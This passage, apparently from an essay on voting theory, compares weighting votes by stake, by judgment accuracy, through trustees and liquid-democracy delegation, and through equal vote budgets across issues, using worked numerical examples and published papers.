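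The average must also be taken over votes, not people, as she puts it when she restates the theorem in her next chapter. If 100 people with one vote each support the better option with probability 0.6, and 20 people with ten votes each support it with probability 0.4, average competence is 0.57 across people but only 0.47 across votes. A large electorate with these proportions would almost always choose the worse option.

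Shared evidence causes a different kind of dependence, which adding voters doesn't remove. In another of Berndt Rasmussen's examples, the evidence is equally likely to be good or poor, and each voter is right with probability 0.9 when it is good and 0.3 when it is poor. Voters are right 60 percent of the time on average, but a majority of three is right only 59.4 percent of the time, and a very large majority only half the time, because it is nearly always wrong when the evidence is poor. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) prove that large crowds still do better than small ones in cases like this, provided voters face easy problems more often than hard ones.

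Berndt Rasmussen regrets that no theorem covers shared evidence and unequal stakes together. This gap looks fairly easy to close for large electorates, because different people's errors are independent again once the evidence is fixed. If every voter's bundle of votes is small, the electorate will be right roughly as often as the evidence is good enough to raise the average competence across votes above one half.

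### Near-certainty is a low bar

Berndt Rasmussen calls a rule "weakly collectively optimal" if it picks the right option with near certainty. Many rules can meet this standard at once. When one option is right for everyone and voters are better than chance, a large electorate will almost certainly choose it with equal votes, log-odds weights, stake weights, or even weights based on something irrelevant, such as shoe size.

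The rules differ in how quickly they get there. For 100 independent judges, half with a competence of 0.9 and half with 0.6, the formulas in *Calibrate, Don't Curate* put the chance of a wrong decision below about 4 in a million with equal votes and below about 4 in 100 million with log-odds weights. The difference is negligible in practice, although equal votes are still not the best rule. In the panel of five judges discussed earlier, the same kind of difference in weights raised the chance of a correct decision by five percentage points.

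When interests diverge, near-certainty excludes some voting rules, such as equal votes in the Cambridge referendum. But it doesn't single out stake weights, since any ratio above nine votes to one would also work there if renters and homeowners are equally accurate. Showing that stake weights are best requires comparing them with the alternatives in groups small enough for mistakes to happen. In such groups they can do worse than the alternatives, as they did in the vote on closing the street.

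### When people with more at stake know more

Berndt Rasmussen, following a suggestion by the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius, remarks that people with more at stake in a decision may take more trouble to inform themselves. She notes that this could help or be "really, quite harmful". Their better judgment of their own interests adds votes for the better option when they would gain from it, but takes votes away when they would lose.

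In the Cambridge referendum with 100 voters, ten are renters with 100 votes each. If every voter has a competence of 0.6, the new buildings are approved about 64 percent of the time. If the renters' greater stake leads them to study the proposal until their competence reaches 0.9, approval becomes almost certain.

A vote on a sugar tariff could go the other way. Suppose the tariff would benefit 100 growers by 40 units each and cost 6,000 consumers 1 unit each. The consumers have 60 percent of the total stake, and the country would be 2,000 units better off without the tariff. But a grower's income depends on the result, while a consumer would hardly notice it when shopping. Say the growers are right about their own interests with probability 0.9 and the consumers with probability 0.6.

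With stake weights, growers are expected to cast 3,600 votes for the tariff, and mistaken consumers another 2,400. Consumers who judge correctly are expected to cast 3,600 votes against it, and mistaken growers another 400. The tariff passes by 60 to 40. Everyone is better than chance at judging her own interest, but the average vote has only a 40 percent chance of going to the better option. Berndt Rasmussen's condition therefore fails, and a larger electorate would make the wrong result more certain.

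Equal votes would reject the tariff, by 3,610 to 2,490, because they give the growers little power. Stake weights can therefore do worse than equal votes when accuracy rises with stakes, since they give the most votes to the people who least often misjudge their own interests. Equal votes are not better in general, though, since they fail in the Cambridge case.

The link between stakes and knowledge may be weaker than this. Berndt Rasmussen mentions the economist Anthony Downs's point that becoming informed takes time and effort. A single voter rarely decides an election, so even someone with a great deal to lose may not find it worthwhile to study the options. The growers probably know about the tariff anyway, because they follow the price of sugar for their business. How well people understand their interests may depend less on the size of the stake than on whether the matter is part of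 their daily work.

### Why discounting by accuracy makes it worse

Using weights of s(2p − 1), which are the best weights for independent interests, to correct for the consumers' poor judgment would widen the tariff's winning margin from 60–40 to about 76–24. The growers' votes would count for 80 percent of their stakes and the consumers' for 20 percent, so the tariff would get 3,360 votes against 1,040.

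When votes are weighted by stake, a bloc of people with the same interest gives the option that suits it a net vote equal to the bloc's total stake times its accuracy margin, 2p − 1. The consumers contribute 6,000 × 0.2 = 1,200 net votes against the tariff, and the growers contribute 4,000 × 0.8 = 3,200 for it. The consumers' mistakes already reduce their net vote, because two-fifths of their votes go to the wrong side. Weights of s(2p − 1) multiply each bloc's net vote by its accuracy margin a second time, which reduces the consumers' to 240 and the growers' to 2,560.

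Goodin and Spiekermann (2014), in *Epistemic Solidarity as a Political Strategy*, analyse contests of this kind between a large group they call the Masses and a smaller, more accurate one they call the Elites. They give everybody one vote, but the algebra is the same with stakes in place of headcounts. For the consumers to win, their accuracy must exceed

(4,000/6,000) × (0.9 − 0.5) + 0.5 = 0.767.

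With weights of s(2p − 1), it would have to exceed 0.827. In Wolff's example, which fits the same formula, the minority made no mistakes, so the majority needed an accuracy of 0.833 but had only 0.8.

### Finding each bloc's interest first

A single consumer's vote is weak evidence, but 6,000 together are very strong evidence. If 3,600 consumers vote against the tariff and 2,400 for it, the tariff is almost certainly bad for consumers. The growers' votes are equally strong evidence of what is good for growers. The two-group formula from the previous section therefore gives each bloc its full stake, and the tariff loses by 6,000 to 4,000, as it would have if nobody had made a mistake.

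Voters can achieve the same thing without a formula. In the strategy that Goodin and Spiekermann call *epistemic solidarity*, people with a common interest hold a ballot among themselves before the election, then all vote for the option that won it. In one of their calculations, 100 workers, each with an accuracy of 0.55, face 21 managers, each with an accuracy of 0.7. The option that is better for the workers wins 56 percent of the time if neither group holds a ballot first, 84 percent if only the workers do, and 16 percent if only the managers do.

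By Goodin and Spiekermann's formulas, the consumers in the tariff vote would win on average if at least 42 percent of them pooled their votes and no growers did, or if at least 58 percent of them and all the growers did. In one of Goodin and Spiekermann's own examples, just over 6 percent of the Masses are enough, because the Masses outnumber the Elites by five to one, while the consumers outnumber the growers by only three to two.

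The strategy of pooling votes depends on people knowing whose interests they share. That is easy for sugar growers, but harder for somebody who buys sugar and also works for a firm that supplies the growers. Goodin and Spiekermann simulate voters who sometimes join the wrong group. When only the people who think they are Elites pool their votes, the actual Elites can do best if about 15 percent of people misidentify themselves. Some of the Masses then join the Elites' internal ballot, are outvoted, and vote for the Elites' option in the election.

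If nobody knows who belongs to which bloc, dividing each voter's stake by their accuracy margin, instead of multiplying, would in principle work in large electorates. A consumer then gets 1/0.2 = 5 votes and a grower 40/0.8 = 50, and the tariff loses by 18,500 to 16,500. The difference of 2,000 is exactly the net stake. As long as errors are independent, this rule gets the net stake right on average, whatever the pattern of interests. But it gives people more votes if they are known to judge badly, and it is unreliable in small groups. With 60 consumers and one grower, it would reject the tariff only about 64 percent of the time, compared with more than 90 percent if the consumers held their own ballot first.

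Multiplying by the accuracy margin and dividing by it can't both be right for the same situation. If each person's vote were the only evidence about her interest, which is the assumption behind s(2p − 1), each of the 2,400 consumers who voted for the tariff would have a 60 percent chance of gaining from it, and the tariff's expected benefit would be 3,360 − 1,040 = 2,320 units. The tariff actually costs the country 2,000 units. The estimate is wrong because it leaves out the other consumers' votes, which show that those 2,400 were mistaken.

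The vote count would reveal the error. If the tariff were equally likely to help or hurt each consumer, independently of the others, 6,000 consumers would divide almost evenly, and a split of 3,600 to 2,400 would practically never happen. A group that wants to use s(2p − 1) therefore needs both an accurate estimate of each person's stake and competence and interests that are independent across people. Such independence is least likely in elections where large groups stand to gain or lose together.

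## Handing a voting share to a better judge: trustees and delegates

Weighting votes by s(2p − 1) shrinks the vote of anyone who judges her own interests badly. A person who is right 60 percent of the time casts only a fifth of her stake. Nobody casts the rest, so her interests count for less in the result. A group can instead keep her share at full size and let a better judge cast some of it for her, either a trustee the group appoints or a delegate she chooses.

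### A fixed share with two holders

Brighouse and Fleurbaey propose trustees for people who lack moral competence, by which they mean the ability to recognize and promote one's own interests and to take account of other people's. They briefly consider a hybrid rule that makes everybody's power proportional to both stakes and moral competence, but they reject it for ordinary adults. Measuring moral competence is highly controversial, and a public finding that someone has little of it would hurt her standing with others. They therefore set a threshold above which the group ignores differences in competence. A person below it has power in proportion to her competence, and a trustee takes the rest of her share.

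They base this on a principle they consider more basic than votes in proportion to stakes: "All individuals should have their interests effectively represented in proportion to their stakes." Respect and autonomy then require that people represent themselves whenever they can. If a person can't, her stake still determines the size of her voting share, which should go to the trustee most likely to take correct account of her interests. Multiplying her stake by her competence would instead reduce her share, to everyone else's benefit.

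Age is an acceptable test of competence for children, because most of them mature at about the same time and excluding them carries no stigma. Prisoners keep a stake in decisions that will affect them after their release, so Brighouse and Fleurbaey think taking away their votes is usually unjustified. Future generations can't vote, so others must hold their entire share.

On the main political issues, Brighouse and Fleurbaey would spread children's share of the vote equally over the electorate rather than give it to parents. Parents may know what is good for their own child in the short term, but Brighouse and Fleurbaey doubt that they are especially good judges of children's long-term political interests. If adults have equal votes, spreading the share raises every adult's weight by the same amount, so it can't change any result by itself. The children benefit only if adults think of them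 when voting. If adults' votes are weighted by unequal stakes, the extra votes can change the result. When three adults have stakes of 3, 1 and 1, the first decides alone. If they also hold equal parts of a children's share of 6, their weights are 5, 3 and 3, and any two of them can decide.

Ignoring differences above the threshold can reduce the total benefit. Suppose three people have a stake of 1 each, their interests are independent, and they are right about them with probabilities 0.95, 0.6 and 0.6. Equal votes yield 1.825 units on average, and letting the first person decide yields 1.95. Equal votes are still better if being publicly ranked as poor judges would harm the other two by more than 0.125 units in total.

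### The best split

Brighouse and Fleurbaey don't give a scale for turning competence into a share. To see what the split should be, suppose a person with stake s is right about her interest 60 percent of the time and her trustee is right 90 percent of the time. Suppose also that their errors are independent, that both options are equally likely to suit her before either of them judges, and that nobody else's vote is evidence about her interest.

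If both vote for A, the odds that A is better for her are 9 × 1.5 = 13.5 to 1. By the general formula, her expected gain from A is then s × (13.5 − 1)/(13.5 + 1) = 0.862s. If the trustee votes for A and she votes for B, the odds are 9/1.5 = 6 to 1 in favour of A, and her expected gain from it is s × 5/7 = 0.714s. The two weights must therefore satisfy

trustee's weight + person's weight = 0.862s

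trustee's weight − person's weight = 0.714s,

so the trustee should have about 0.79s and the person about 0.07s. The next table compares this with two ways of sharing out the whole of s.

| Person's part, trustee's part | Net weight if they agree | Net weight on the trustee's side if they disagree |
|---|---|---|
| 0.07s, 0.79s (best) | 0.86s | 0.71s |
| 0.2s, 0.8s (person keeps 2p − 1) | 1.00s | 0.60s |
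| 0.6s, 0.4s (person keeps p) | 1.00s | −0.20s |

Letting the person keep a part of her share equal to p is a mistake, because whenever she and the better judge disagree, the share goes to the side that is probably worse for her. Letting her keep 2p − 1 favors the right side but exaggerates the difference between agreement and disagreement.

Under the best split, her own vote never overrides the trustee's. It only changes how much the share counts against other people's votes. Suppose the only other voter prefers B, is never wrong about her own interest and has a stake of 0.8s. If the person and her trustee both vote for A, A should win by 0.86s to 0.80s. If the trustee votes for A and the person votes for B, B should win by 0.80s to 0.71s.

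So dividing a share between two judges is coherent, but the best weights add up to 0.86s, not s, because the rule discounts her stake for the 7 percent chance that both judges are wrong when they agree. The total would reach s only if one of them were infallible.

Only the ratio between people's weights matters, so this doesn't mean that Brighouse and Fleurbaey's total is too large. Suppose every adult above the threshold is right about her own interest 90 percent of the time. The best weight for such an adult is 0.8 of her stake, but the threshold rule gives her a weight equal to her full stake, which is 1.25 times as much. Scaling all the best weights up by the same factor gives the trustee 0.99s and the person 0.09s, a total of 1.08s, so a fixed total of s is slightly too small in that group.

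### Trustees with other interests

The calculation assumes that the trustee votes for what she thinks is good for the other person. Let r be the probability that her vote matches that person's interest, whatever her reasons for casting it. If the person keeps 0.2s and the trustee has 0.8s, the average net vote for the person's real interest is

0.2s × 0.2 + 0.8s × (2r − 1).

A faithful trustee with r = 0.9 brings this to 0.68s, compared with 0.20s if the person casts the whole share herself. A trustee who votes for her own unrelated interest has r = 0.5, which lowers the figure to 0.04s. If the trustee's interest is the opposite of the person's and she is right about it 90 percent of the time, r is 0.1 and the figure is −0.60s, so the person would be better off if nobody cast her share. Such a trustee would do more harm if she were more skilful, because she would make fewer of the mistakes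 that help the person.

The transfer helps exactly when r is above 0.6, the person's own accuracy. If the trustee's own interest is unrelated to the person's, she meets this condition by voting on the person's behalf more than a quarter of the time. If their interests are opposed, she must do so more than five-eighths of the time. A group that selects trustees for their good judgment, without asking whose interests they will serve, could therefore leave people worse represented than before.

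### Liquid democracy

In liquid democracy, each voter either votes directly or delegates her vote to anyone she likes, for that decision only. A delegate may usually pass the votes she has received to someone else. Germany's Pirate Party has used the system, and many decentralized autonomous organizations use it now.

Ade, Michelini and Vigiani (2022), in *Proportionality in Liquid Democracy and Representative Democracy*, ask whether delegation moves votes towards the people with the most at stake. Their model is based on the idea that people take more trouble over decisions that affect them more. Each person has one best option but may not know which it is. With m options, someone with a stake of S, a whole number from 0 to m − 1, can narrow the choice to m − S options, so a person with no stake can't rule out any option, while a person with the highest stake knows which is best for her.

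Everyone starts with one vote and knows which options everyone else is still considering. A voter looks for the person whose remaining options include the smallest proportion that she has ruled out. If several people tie, she picks whoever has the fewest options left. She may pick herself, and she has ruled out none of her own remaining options, so under liquid democracy she delegates only to somebody whose remaining options are all among hers.

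Ade and colleagues illustrate this with a vote on whether a new airport should have one, two, three or four runways. Bob lives next to the site and knows he wants one runway. Alice lives across the city and has ruled out only the four-runway option. Dylan has no stake and no opinion. Charlie and Eve have each narrowed the choice to two options, and neither is considering one runway. Alice and Dylan delegate to Bob, who then has three of the five votes. Under representative democracy, where only a fixed set of politicians may vote, the result depends on who the politicians are. If Dylan is the only politician, the person with the least at stake casts all five votes.

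Ade and colleagues call a system proportional if people with higher stakes always have more votes on average, and people with equal stakes have equally many. The averages are over every combination of option sets that the stakes allow. They prove that liquid democracy is always proportional, and that for some groups no choice of politicians makes representative democracy proportional. Their example for the second claim has five options and three people with stakes of 1, 2 and 3, but it contains a counting error. By the paper's own definitions, making the second and third people politicians does give the third more votes. The argument works with seven options.

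| Stake | Average votes, liquid democracy | Average votes, second and third people as politicians |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.41 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.02 | 1.57 |
| 3 | 1.57 | 1.43 |

In the last column, the person with a stake of 2 gets more votes than the person with a stake of 3. One politician has five options left and the other has four, so a single option that the first person dislikes is a smaller proportion of the five-option list. Every other choice of politicians also fails, because it gives two people with different stakes the same number of votes or gives the first person more votes than someone with a higher stake.

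The figures for liquid democracy rise with the stakes but aren't proportional to them in Brighouse and Fleurbaey's sense, which would require 0.5, 1 and 1.5 votes. More importantly, the model makes knowledge depend entirely on stakes, so delegating to the best informed also means delegating to the most affected. If knowledge didn't match stakes, as with the coastal engineer who has a small plot, people would still delegate to the best informed, and the person with the smallest stake could end up with the most votes. Ade and colleagues regard it as controversial that people can measure their stakes, adjust their effort accordingly and turn that effort into knowledge. They also consider complete information about other people's preferences a strong assumption.

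### Delegating votes that match stakes

Since everyone in this model starts with one vote, Dylan's delegation adds as much to Bob's weight as Alice's does, although Dylan has nothing at stake. A group that wants to respect stakes could give people votes in proportion to their stakes and then let them delegate those votes. A delegate's weight would be her own stake plus the stakes of the people she votes on behalf of. Her competence would affect how many people choose her, but the weight each person adds would depend on that person's stake.

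In the sea wall vote, the engineer would start with 1 vote and each of the three residents with 10. If everyone knows the wall will affect all four plots alike, the residents should delegate to the engineer, who then has all 31 votes and is right 95 percent of the time. If everyone knows it will affect each plot independently, the engineer's vote matches a resident's interest only half the time, so the residents should keep their votes and decide by majority, which is the best rule for that case. Delegation can therefore produce the best result in both cases, which no fixed set of weights did.

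If the residents don't know which case they are in, they may delegate too readily. Let q again be the probability that the wall affects all the plots alike. The engineer's vote then matches a resident's interest with probability 0.5 + 0.45q, which exceeds the resident's own 0.6 once q is above 22 percent. But the group should let the engineer decide alone only when q is above 29 percent. Between those values, she should still lose if all three residents oppose her. A resident who delegates can improve her own representation, but she also withdraws evidence that the other residents could have used. The loss is small, about 0.1 units at q = 25 percent.

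Delegation also avoids Brighouse and Fleurbaey's objections to ranking adults, because nobody has to measure competence in public and a voter who delegates chooses her own representative. But many delegators will rely on reputation, which Brighouse and Fleurbaey count as an illegitimate source of influence.

### How many people should delegate

When the same answer is correct for everyone, a person who delegates her whole vote to a better judge gives that judge more weight but removes her own judgment from the count. Zhang and Grossi (2021), in *Tracking Truth by Weighting Proxies in Liquid Democracy*, calculate the effect on accuracy for the panel discussed earlier, with competences of 0.9, 0.9, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.6. If one weak judge delegates to a strong one, accuracy rises from 0.877 to 0.918, and no other pattern of whole-vote delegation does better. If judges may split their votes, accuracy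 peaks at 0.927 when each weak judge keeps about 0.36 of a vote and divides the rest equally between the two strong ones, which makes the weights proportional to the log-odds of each judge being correct.

Withholding votes can have the same effect as splitting them. Strnad finds that partial abstention, in which people cast only some of their votes, compares well with delegation when the same answer is right for everyone. If each strong judge casts a whole vote and each weak judge casts 0.18 of one, their votes are again in proportion to their log-odds of being right. Nobody has to identify a better judge, but each person must know her own competence accurately. Withholding votes does no harm in this case because only the ratios between people's votes affect the result. When interests are separate, a person who casts less of her share than others do also reduces the representation of her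 own interests.

A few delegations too many can reduce a group's accuracy by more than the right number would increase it. Dhillon, Kotsialou and colleagues (2023), in *Information Aggregation with Delegation of Votes*, consider an expert with a competence of 0.7 and eight other voters with 0.6. The expert's log-odds weight is 2.09 times each other voter's, so exactly one person should delegate to her. But it is also an equilibrium for two people to delegate to the expert and three others to delegate to fellow non-experts, leaving four people to vote, because nobody can improve the outcome by changing only her own choice.

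| Delegations | Probability of the right choice |
|---|---|
| none | 0.757 |
| one, to the expert | 0.759 |
| five, in the bad equilibrium | 0.720 |
| all eight, to the expert | 0.700 |

Experiments suggest that people often delegate too much. *Liquid Democracy or Direct Democracy?* (Mooers, Campbell and colleagues, 2022) proves that some delegation to experts can always improve on universal voting, provided there is more than one non-expert. In the paper's laboratory experiment, however, people delegated two to three times as often as they should have, and groups that could delegate did worse than universal voting in three of four comparisons. The differences weren't statistically significant, but in simulations that resampled the experimental data, universal voting was right more than two-thirds of the time when the two methods disagreed. A second experiment, in which people judged the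 direction of moving dots without knowing exactly how accurate anyone was, also favoured universal voting. In both experiments, delegated votes went only to people whom the researchers had correctly identified as experts, so mistaken choices of delegate don't explain the result.

### When one delegate holds many shares

Over-delegation is worst when everyone chooses the same person. *When is Liquid Democracy Possible?* (Chatterjee, Gilbert and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which one person with a competence of 4/5 is connected to everybody else, and the others, who each have a competence of 2/3, are connected only to her. As the group grows, direct voting becomes almost certain to find the right answer. If everyone delegates to the central person, the group is right only 80 percent of the time, because she casts all the votes on the same evidence. The paper also proves that simple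 delegation rules can beat direct voting in networks where everyone is connected to everyone else, or where each person has a limited number of connections, as long as enough people delegate and votes don't become too concentrated.

Spreading votes over many delegates doesn't help if the same misinformation can mislead them all. In *Liquid democracy under vote correlation*, Gilbert, Schmid and colleagues (2026) study people who delegate before seeing a public report that may improve some voters' judgment and mislead others. Suppose ordinary voters are right 60 percent of the time after any report, while experts are right 95 percent of the time after a good report and 35 percent after a bad one. If good and bad reports are equally likely, experts average 65 percent. Yet a large electorate voting directly is almost always right, while a large body of experts is right only when the report is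 good. Gilbert and colleagues examine one safeguard, delegating only to people who judge clearly better after either kind of report.

Delegates' preferences may be unknown too. *Vote Delegation with Unknown Preferences* (Gersbach, Mamageishvili and Schneider, 2021) finds that delegation then raises the chance of winning for the option that was less likely to win without it. Suppose three voters each prefer A with probability 0.6, and two other people each give their vote to one of the three at random. Without the extra votes, A would win 64.8 percent of the time. With probability one-third, both votes go to the same person, who then decides the outcome alone and chooses A 60 percent of the time. If the votes go to different people, A's chance is unchanged, so overall it falls to 63.2 percent.

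Decentralized autonomous organizations, which usually start from one vote per token, provide evidence about delegation in practice. Hall and Miyazaki (2024), in *What Happens When Anyone Can Be Your Representative?*, find that small holders are more likely to delegate and that more active voters attract more delegations. This suggests that holders pay some attention to how delegates perform, though activity isn't the same as competence. Messias and Ide (2025), in *Fairness in Token Delegation*, report that a single delegate controls at least half of the delegated voting power in the Ethereum Name Service, which assigns readable names to blockchain addresses. They attribute such concentration partly to a popular website that lists delegates by voting power, which makes those with the most votes the easiest to find. They also used a language model to infer holders' priorities from forum posts,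 and found that these priorities often didn't match delegates' past behaviour. The comparison covers only forum posters whose accounts could be traced, who are probably more engaged than most holders.

Even a faithful and infallible delegate can misrepresent people if she must cast all her votes the same way. Suppose ten people with a stake of 1 each delegate to her, and six would gain from A and four from B. The group gains a net 2 units from A, so she casts all ten votes for A and outvotes another group with 5 units at stake in B. A wins, though the total gain across both groups would be 3 units higher under B. If she could cast six votes for A and four for B, B would win by 9 to 6, as it should when votes are weighted by stake. A trustee who votes on behalf of both herself and someone else also needs to be able to split her votes.

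## Equal budgets of votes spread across several issues

When a group has several decisions to make, people can move their votes from one decision to another as well as delegate them to someone else. Even if everyone starts with the same total, voters can have unequal weights on any one issue. These weights result from their own choices, so nobody has to rank people by competence or stake.

### Votes where people judge best

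In *A (mainly epistemic) case for multiple-vote majority rule*, Bradley and Thompson (2011) use such a budget to make groups more accurate. A group that must accept or reject ten propositions gives each member ten votes. She may put all ten on one proposition, one on each, or anything in between, and the group accepts a proposition if it gets more votes for than against. Bradley and Thompson assume that people care only about the truth and that their votes are independent across people and propositions. They also assume that each person knows which propositions she is more likely to judge correctly, but knows little about anyone else's competence.

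In their calculations, each voter has five votes to spend on five propositions. Her competence p is about 0.86 on her best proposition and 0.70, 0.49, 0.28 and 0.12 on the others. Strengths are spread evenly, so on every proposition a fifth of the group is at each level. Voters who spend in proportion to p put two votes on their best proposition, none on their worst and one on each of the others. Voters who spend in proportion to log-odds, ignoring propositions on which they are below one half, put three votes on their best and two on their second best. The table shows the probability that the group is right about a single proposition.

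| Group size | One vote per proposition | Budget spent by p | Budget spent by log-odds | Log-odds weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.48 | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| 15 | 0.47 | 0.86 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| 105 | 0.40 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

A group of five has about a 2.5 percent chance of getting all five propositions right if each member casts one vote on each, and a 46 percent chance if members divide their budgets by log-odds. With budgets divided this way, the member with three votes on a proposition faces only one other voter, who has two, so she decides the outcome and the group is right as often as she is. Weighting votes directly by log-odds is more accurate than the budget only because it gives the worst judges negative weights, which count their votes against the side they were cast for. If those weights were set to zero, the same coalitions would win under both rules in groups of five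 and fifteen, and log-odds weighting would be no more accurate than the budget.

Most of the improvement over simple majority comes from giving no votes to people who are usually wrong. If five voters' competences on each proposition were 0.5, 0.55, 0.6, 0.65 and 0.7, a simple majority would be right 68.4 percent of the time. Moving one vote from each person's worst proposition to her best would raise this to 72.0 percent, a much smaller gain. No other weights would do better.

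Bradley and Thompson argue that their rule is nearly as accurate as rule by experts but keeps participation equal, since everyone has the same number of votes. It also requires less information than log-odds weights, because a voter has to know only that she understands one question better than another, not how much better she is than other voters. If people misjudge this, the group can do worse than under simple majority rule. Bradley and Thompson think such mistakes are unlikely to be the norm, citing evidence that people's estimates of their own ability are related to their actual ability. But that evidence compares different people on the same subject, and the rule requires each person to compare her own ability across subjects.

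People have equal votes over the whole agenda, but not on each decision. In the group of five, one person decides each proposition, and if one proposition matters far more than the rest, its best judge has far more power than anyone else. Spending by log-odds can also mean that some people cast no votes. Bradley and Thompson concede that, for the sake of accuracy, this should happen to anyone whose chance of being right is below one half on every proposition.

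Equal budgets also work against people who are good at everything. Suppose one voter has a competence of 0.9 on one proposition and 0.5 on the other four, while another has 0.9 on all five. The specialist puts all five of her votes on the proposition she understands and the generalist puts only one on it, although their judgments of it are equally reliable. Under the partial abstention that Strnad favours, both would cast the same number of votes on that proposition, provided that voters agree on a common rate for converting log-odds into votes and each has enough votes to apply it. With a budget, each voter's rate in effect depends on how well she judges the other propositions.

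If the same people were the best judges of all five propositions, spending by p would mean that each person casts one vote on each proposition. The five-person group would then decide by simple majority again, with an accuracy of 0.48, compared with 0.92 for log-odds weights.

### Votes where people are affected

The size of a voter's budget can instead depend on their stakes. Goodin and Tanasoca (2014), in *Double Voting*, ask why dual citizens may vote in two countries when nobody may vote twice in the same election. They hold that democratic equality requires everyone to have equal power over the world through voting. Futility Closet's *Ballot Measures* (2015) describes a comparable law that would let a Texan living in Pennsylvania vote in both states, while a native Pennsylvanian could vote only once. This seems unfair even if it is legal.

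Goodin and Tanasoca think someone with property in both Australia and the United States should have a say in both, because she has interests in both. But they think she should divide a fixed amount of voting power between them, casting fractions of a vote that "sum to one". Angell and Huseby (2020), in *The All Affected Principle, and the Weighting of Votes*, call this the Equal Quantum Criterion. They defend a rival, Independent Proportionality, under which a person's weight in each decision depends only on how much that decision affects her compared with other people, and not on her weight in other decisions.

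They illustrate their view with a case much like the three neighbours'. Three proposals each matter immensely to one person, and all three fail under equal votes but pass under stake weights. This is a good argument against one vote per decision, but it doesn't distinguish between the two criteria. If the three people's total stakes are equal, they can get the same result by dividing equal budgets in proportion to their stakes.

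The criteria give different results in another of Angell and Huseby's examples. Albert votes in France and Brita in Sweden, and both fall in love with somebody in Australia, so Australian border rules now matter equally to them. But France has more influence in the world than Sweden, so Albert already has more power, and equalizing their total power would mean giving him a smaller vote in Australia. Angell and Huseby call this "resource fetishism", because it equalizes voting power for its own sake. They think people should have votes because decisions affect their ability to run their own lives, and Albert would have less say than Brita over decisions that affect his life just as much.

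They admit the example is somewhat speculative, since Goodin and Tanasoca don't explain how to measure a state's power. A simpler budget that counted every country's votes alike would avoid this result. But it would still give Albert less weight in Australia if he had more pressing concerns at home, so the objection to making the weights in one decision depend on those in another would remain.

Goodin and Tanasoca mainly worry that weighting each decision separately would give more votes to people with more property. Angell and Huseby reply that a billionaire's money doesn't necessarily give her a strong interest. A poor community that might lose a site important to its way of life could have more at stake than she has in one of her many investments. They accept that some rich people would still have more influence in total.

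They also reject Goodin and Tanasoca's suggestion that having many interests is like having expensive tastes. In their view, your having a say in an extra decision takes nothing from me if the decision doesn't affect me. This reply doesn't cover decisions that affect us both, where a larger weight for you leaves me with a smaller share of the vote. Under Independent Proportionality, only your larger stake in that decision can justify my smaller share.

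Angell and Huseby conclude that Independent Proportionality is the best way to weight votes for anyone who believes that people should have a say in the decisions that affect them. They acknowledge that equal budgets may be easier to run, because no official has to collect information about everyone's interests. They set this advantage aside because Goodin and Tanasoca were describing an ideal, but a real group choosing a voting rule has good reason to care how easy the rule is to run.

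Angell and Huseby also reject Brighouse and Fleurbaey's principle of power in proportion to stakes. They read it as giving people votes according to how far they fall short of what justice entitles them to, so two equally well-off people would have equal votes even if a decision hugely affected only one of them. That seems to be a misreading, since Brighouse and Fleurbaey would give the larger vote to the person more affected. Angell and Huseby also object that giving extra weight to the worse off relies on a theory of justice the voters never chose, which is harder to answer.

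### One budget, two instructions

Jon, Kira, Leo and Mona share a house and have two decisions to make. The first is which of two boilers to buy. Buying the more reliable one is worth 1 unit to each of them. Jon, a heating engineer, picks it with probability 0.9, and each of the others picks it with probability 0.6. The second decision is whether to replace the front steps with a ramp. Jon has 6 units at stake and the others have 1 each. Each of the four is equally likely to gain from the ramp or from the steps, and knows which.

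Everyone has two votes. Kira, Leo and Mona put one on each decision. Jon puts both of his on the boiler if the house tells him to spend them where he best judges what is right for everybody, and both on the ramp if it tells him to spend them where he has most at stake. In the table, a person gains her stake if she gets the option that is better for her and nothing otherwise. A coin toss breaks ties.

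| Jon's votes | Probability of the better boiler | Expected welfare, ramp decision | Expected welfare, both decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| both on the boiler | 0.864 | 5.25 | 8.71 |
| one on each | 0.756 | 6.19 | 9.21 |
| both on the ramp | 0.648 | 7.13 | 9.72 |

So the same two votes raise the group's accuracy under one instruction and its welfare under the other, but they fall slightly short of the best result for each decision. With log-odds weights, Jon alone would choose the boiler and be right 90 percent of the time, and with stake weights he alone would decide about the ramp, yielding 7.5 units of welfare.

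However, spending votes by stake isn't always best for welfare. Moving both of Jon's votes from the boiler to the ramp gains 1.88 units on the ramp and lowers the chance of getting the better boiler by 0.216. If the better boiler were worth 3 units to each of the four, the house would lose 0.216 × 12 = 2.59 units on the boiler. Jon would still have twice as much at stake in the ramp, but the house would do better if he put his votes on the boiler. To serve the whole group, he would need to know how much everybody stands to gain from each decision and how much his votes would improve that decision.

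Someone counting the ballots sees only where Jon's votes went. Two votes on the ramp could come from a person whose daily life depends on it, or equally from a surveyor who has no stake in it but doubts that it would be safe. The group should treat these ballots differently, because only the surveyor's is evidence about what is good for the others. Anyone who knows Jon could guess his reason here, but they couldn't if he were also the best judge of ramps.

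Bradley and Thompson mention that their rule could also let people show how strongly they feel about an issue, but don't pursue the idea. Telling voters which way to use their votes doesn't solve the problem, since some or all of them may ignore the instruction. Futility Closet's *Mixed Motives* (2024) quotes the philosopher Jonathan Wolff, who concludes that under ordinary majority rule, when some people vote for their own interest and others for the common good, the result can't be relied on to reveal either. With a budget, the number of votes on an issue becomes ambiguous too.

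The best way to price extra votes may also depend on whether they are meant to convey preferences or knowledge. Under quadratic voting, each additional vote on the same issue costs more than the last, which works well for combining the preferences of fully informed voters. *Balancing Power in Decentralized Governance* finds that under uncertainty, quadratic voting can do worse than a constant price per vote, because the rising cost discourages better-informed voters from conveying what they know.

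### People greatly affected by every issue

Budgets limit the exaggeration that was a problem in the vote on renovating the pool, because a voter who uses more votes on one issue has fewer left for the others. *Qualitative Voting* (Hortala-Vallve 2007) gives the example of two people who disagree about two issues, where each cares mostly about a different one. With one vote each per issue, they are deadlocked on both, but with budgets each wins the issue that matters more to her. For two voters and two issues, with preferences drawn evenly and independently from a few possible values, Hortala-Vallve proves that no incentive-compatible rule does better on average than budgets.

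Hortala-Vallve also points out the cost, which is that someone with stronger preferences on every issue may not get her way on any of them. If people divide their budgets in proportion to their stakes, a person's weight on an issue is

(her stake in that issue) / (her total stake in all the issues).

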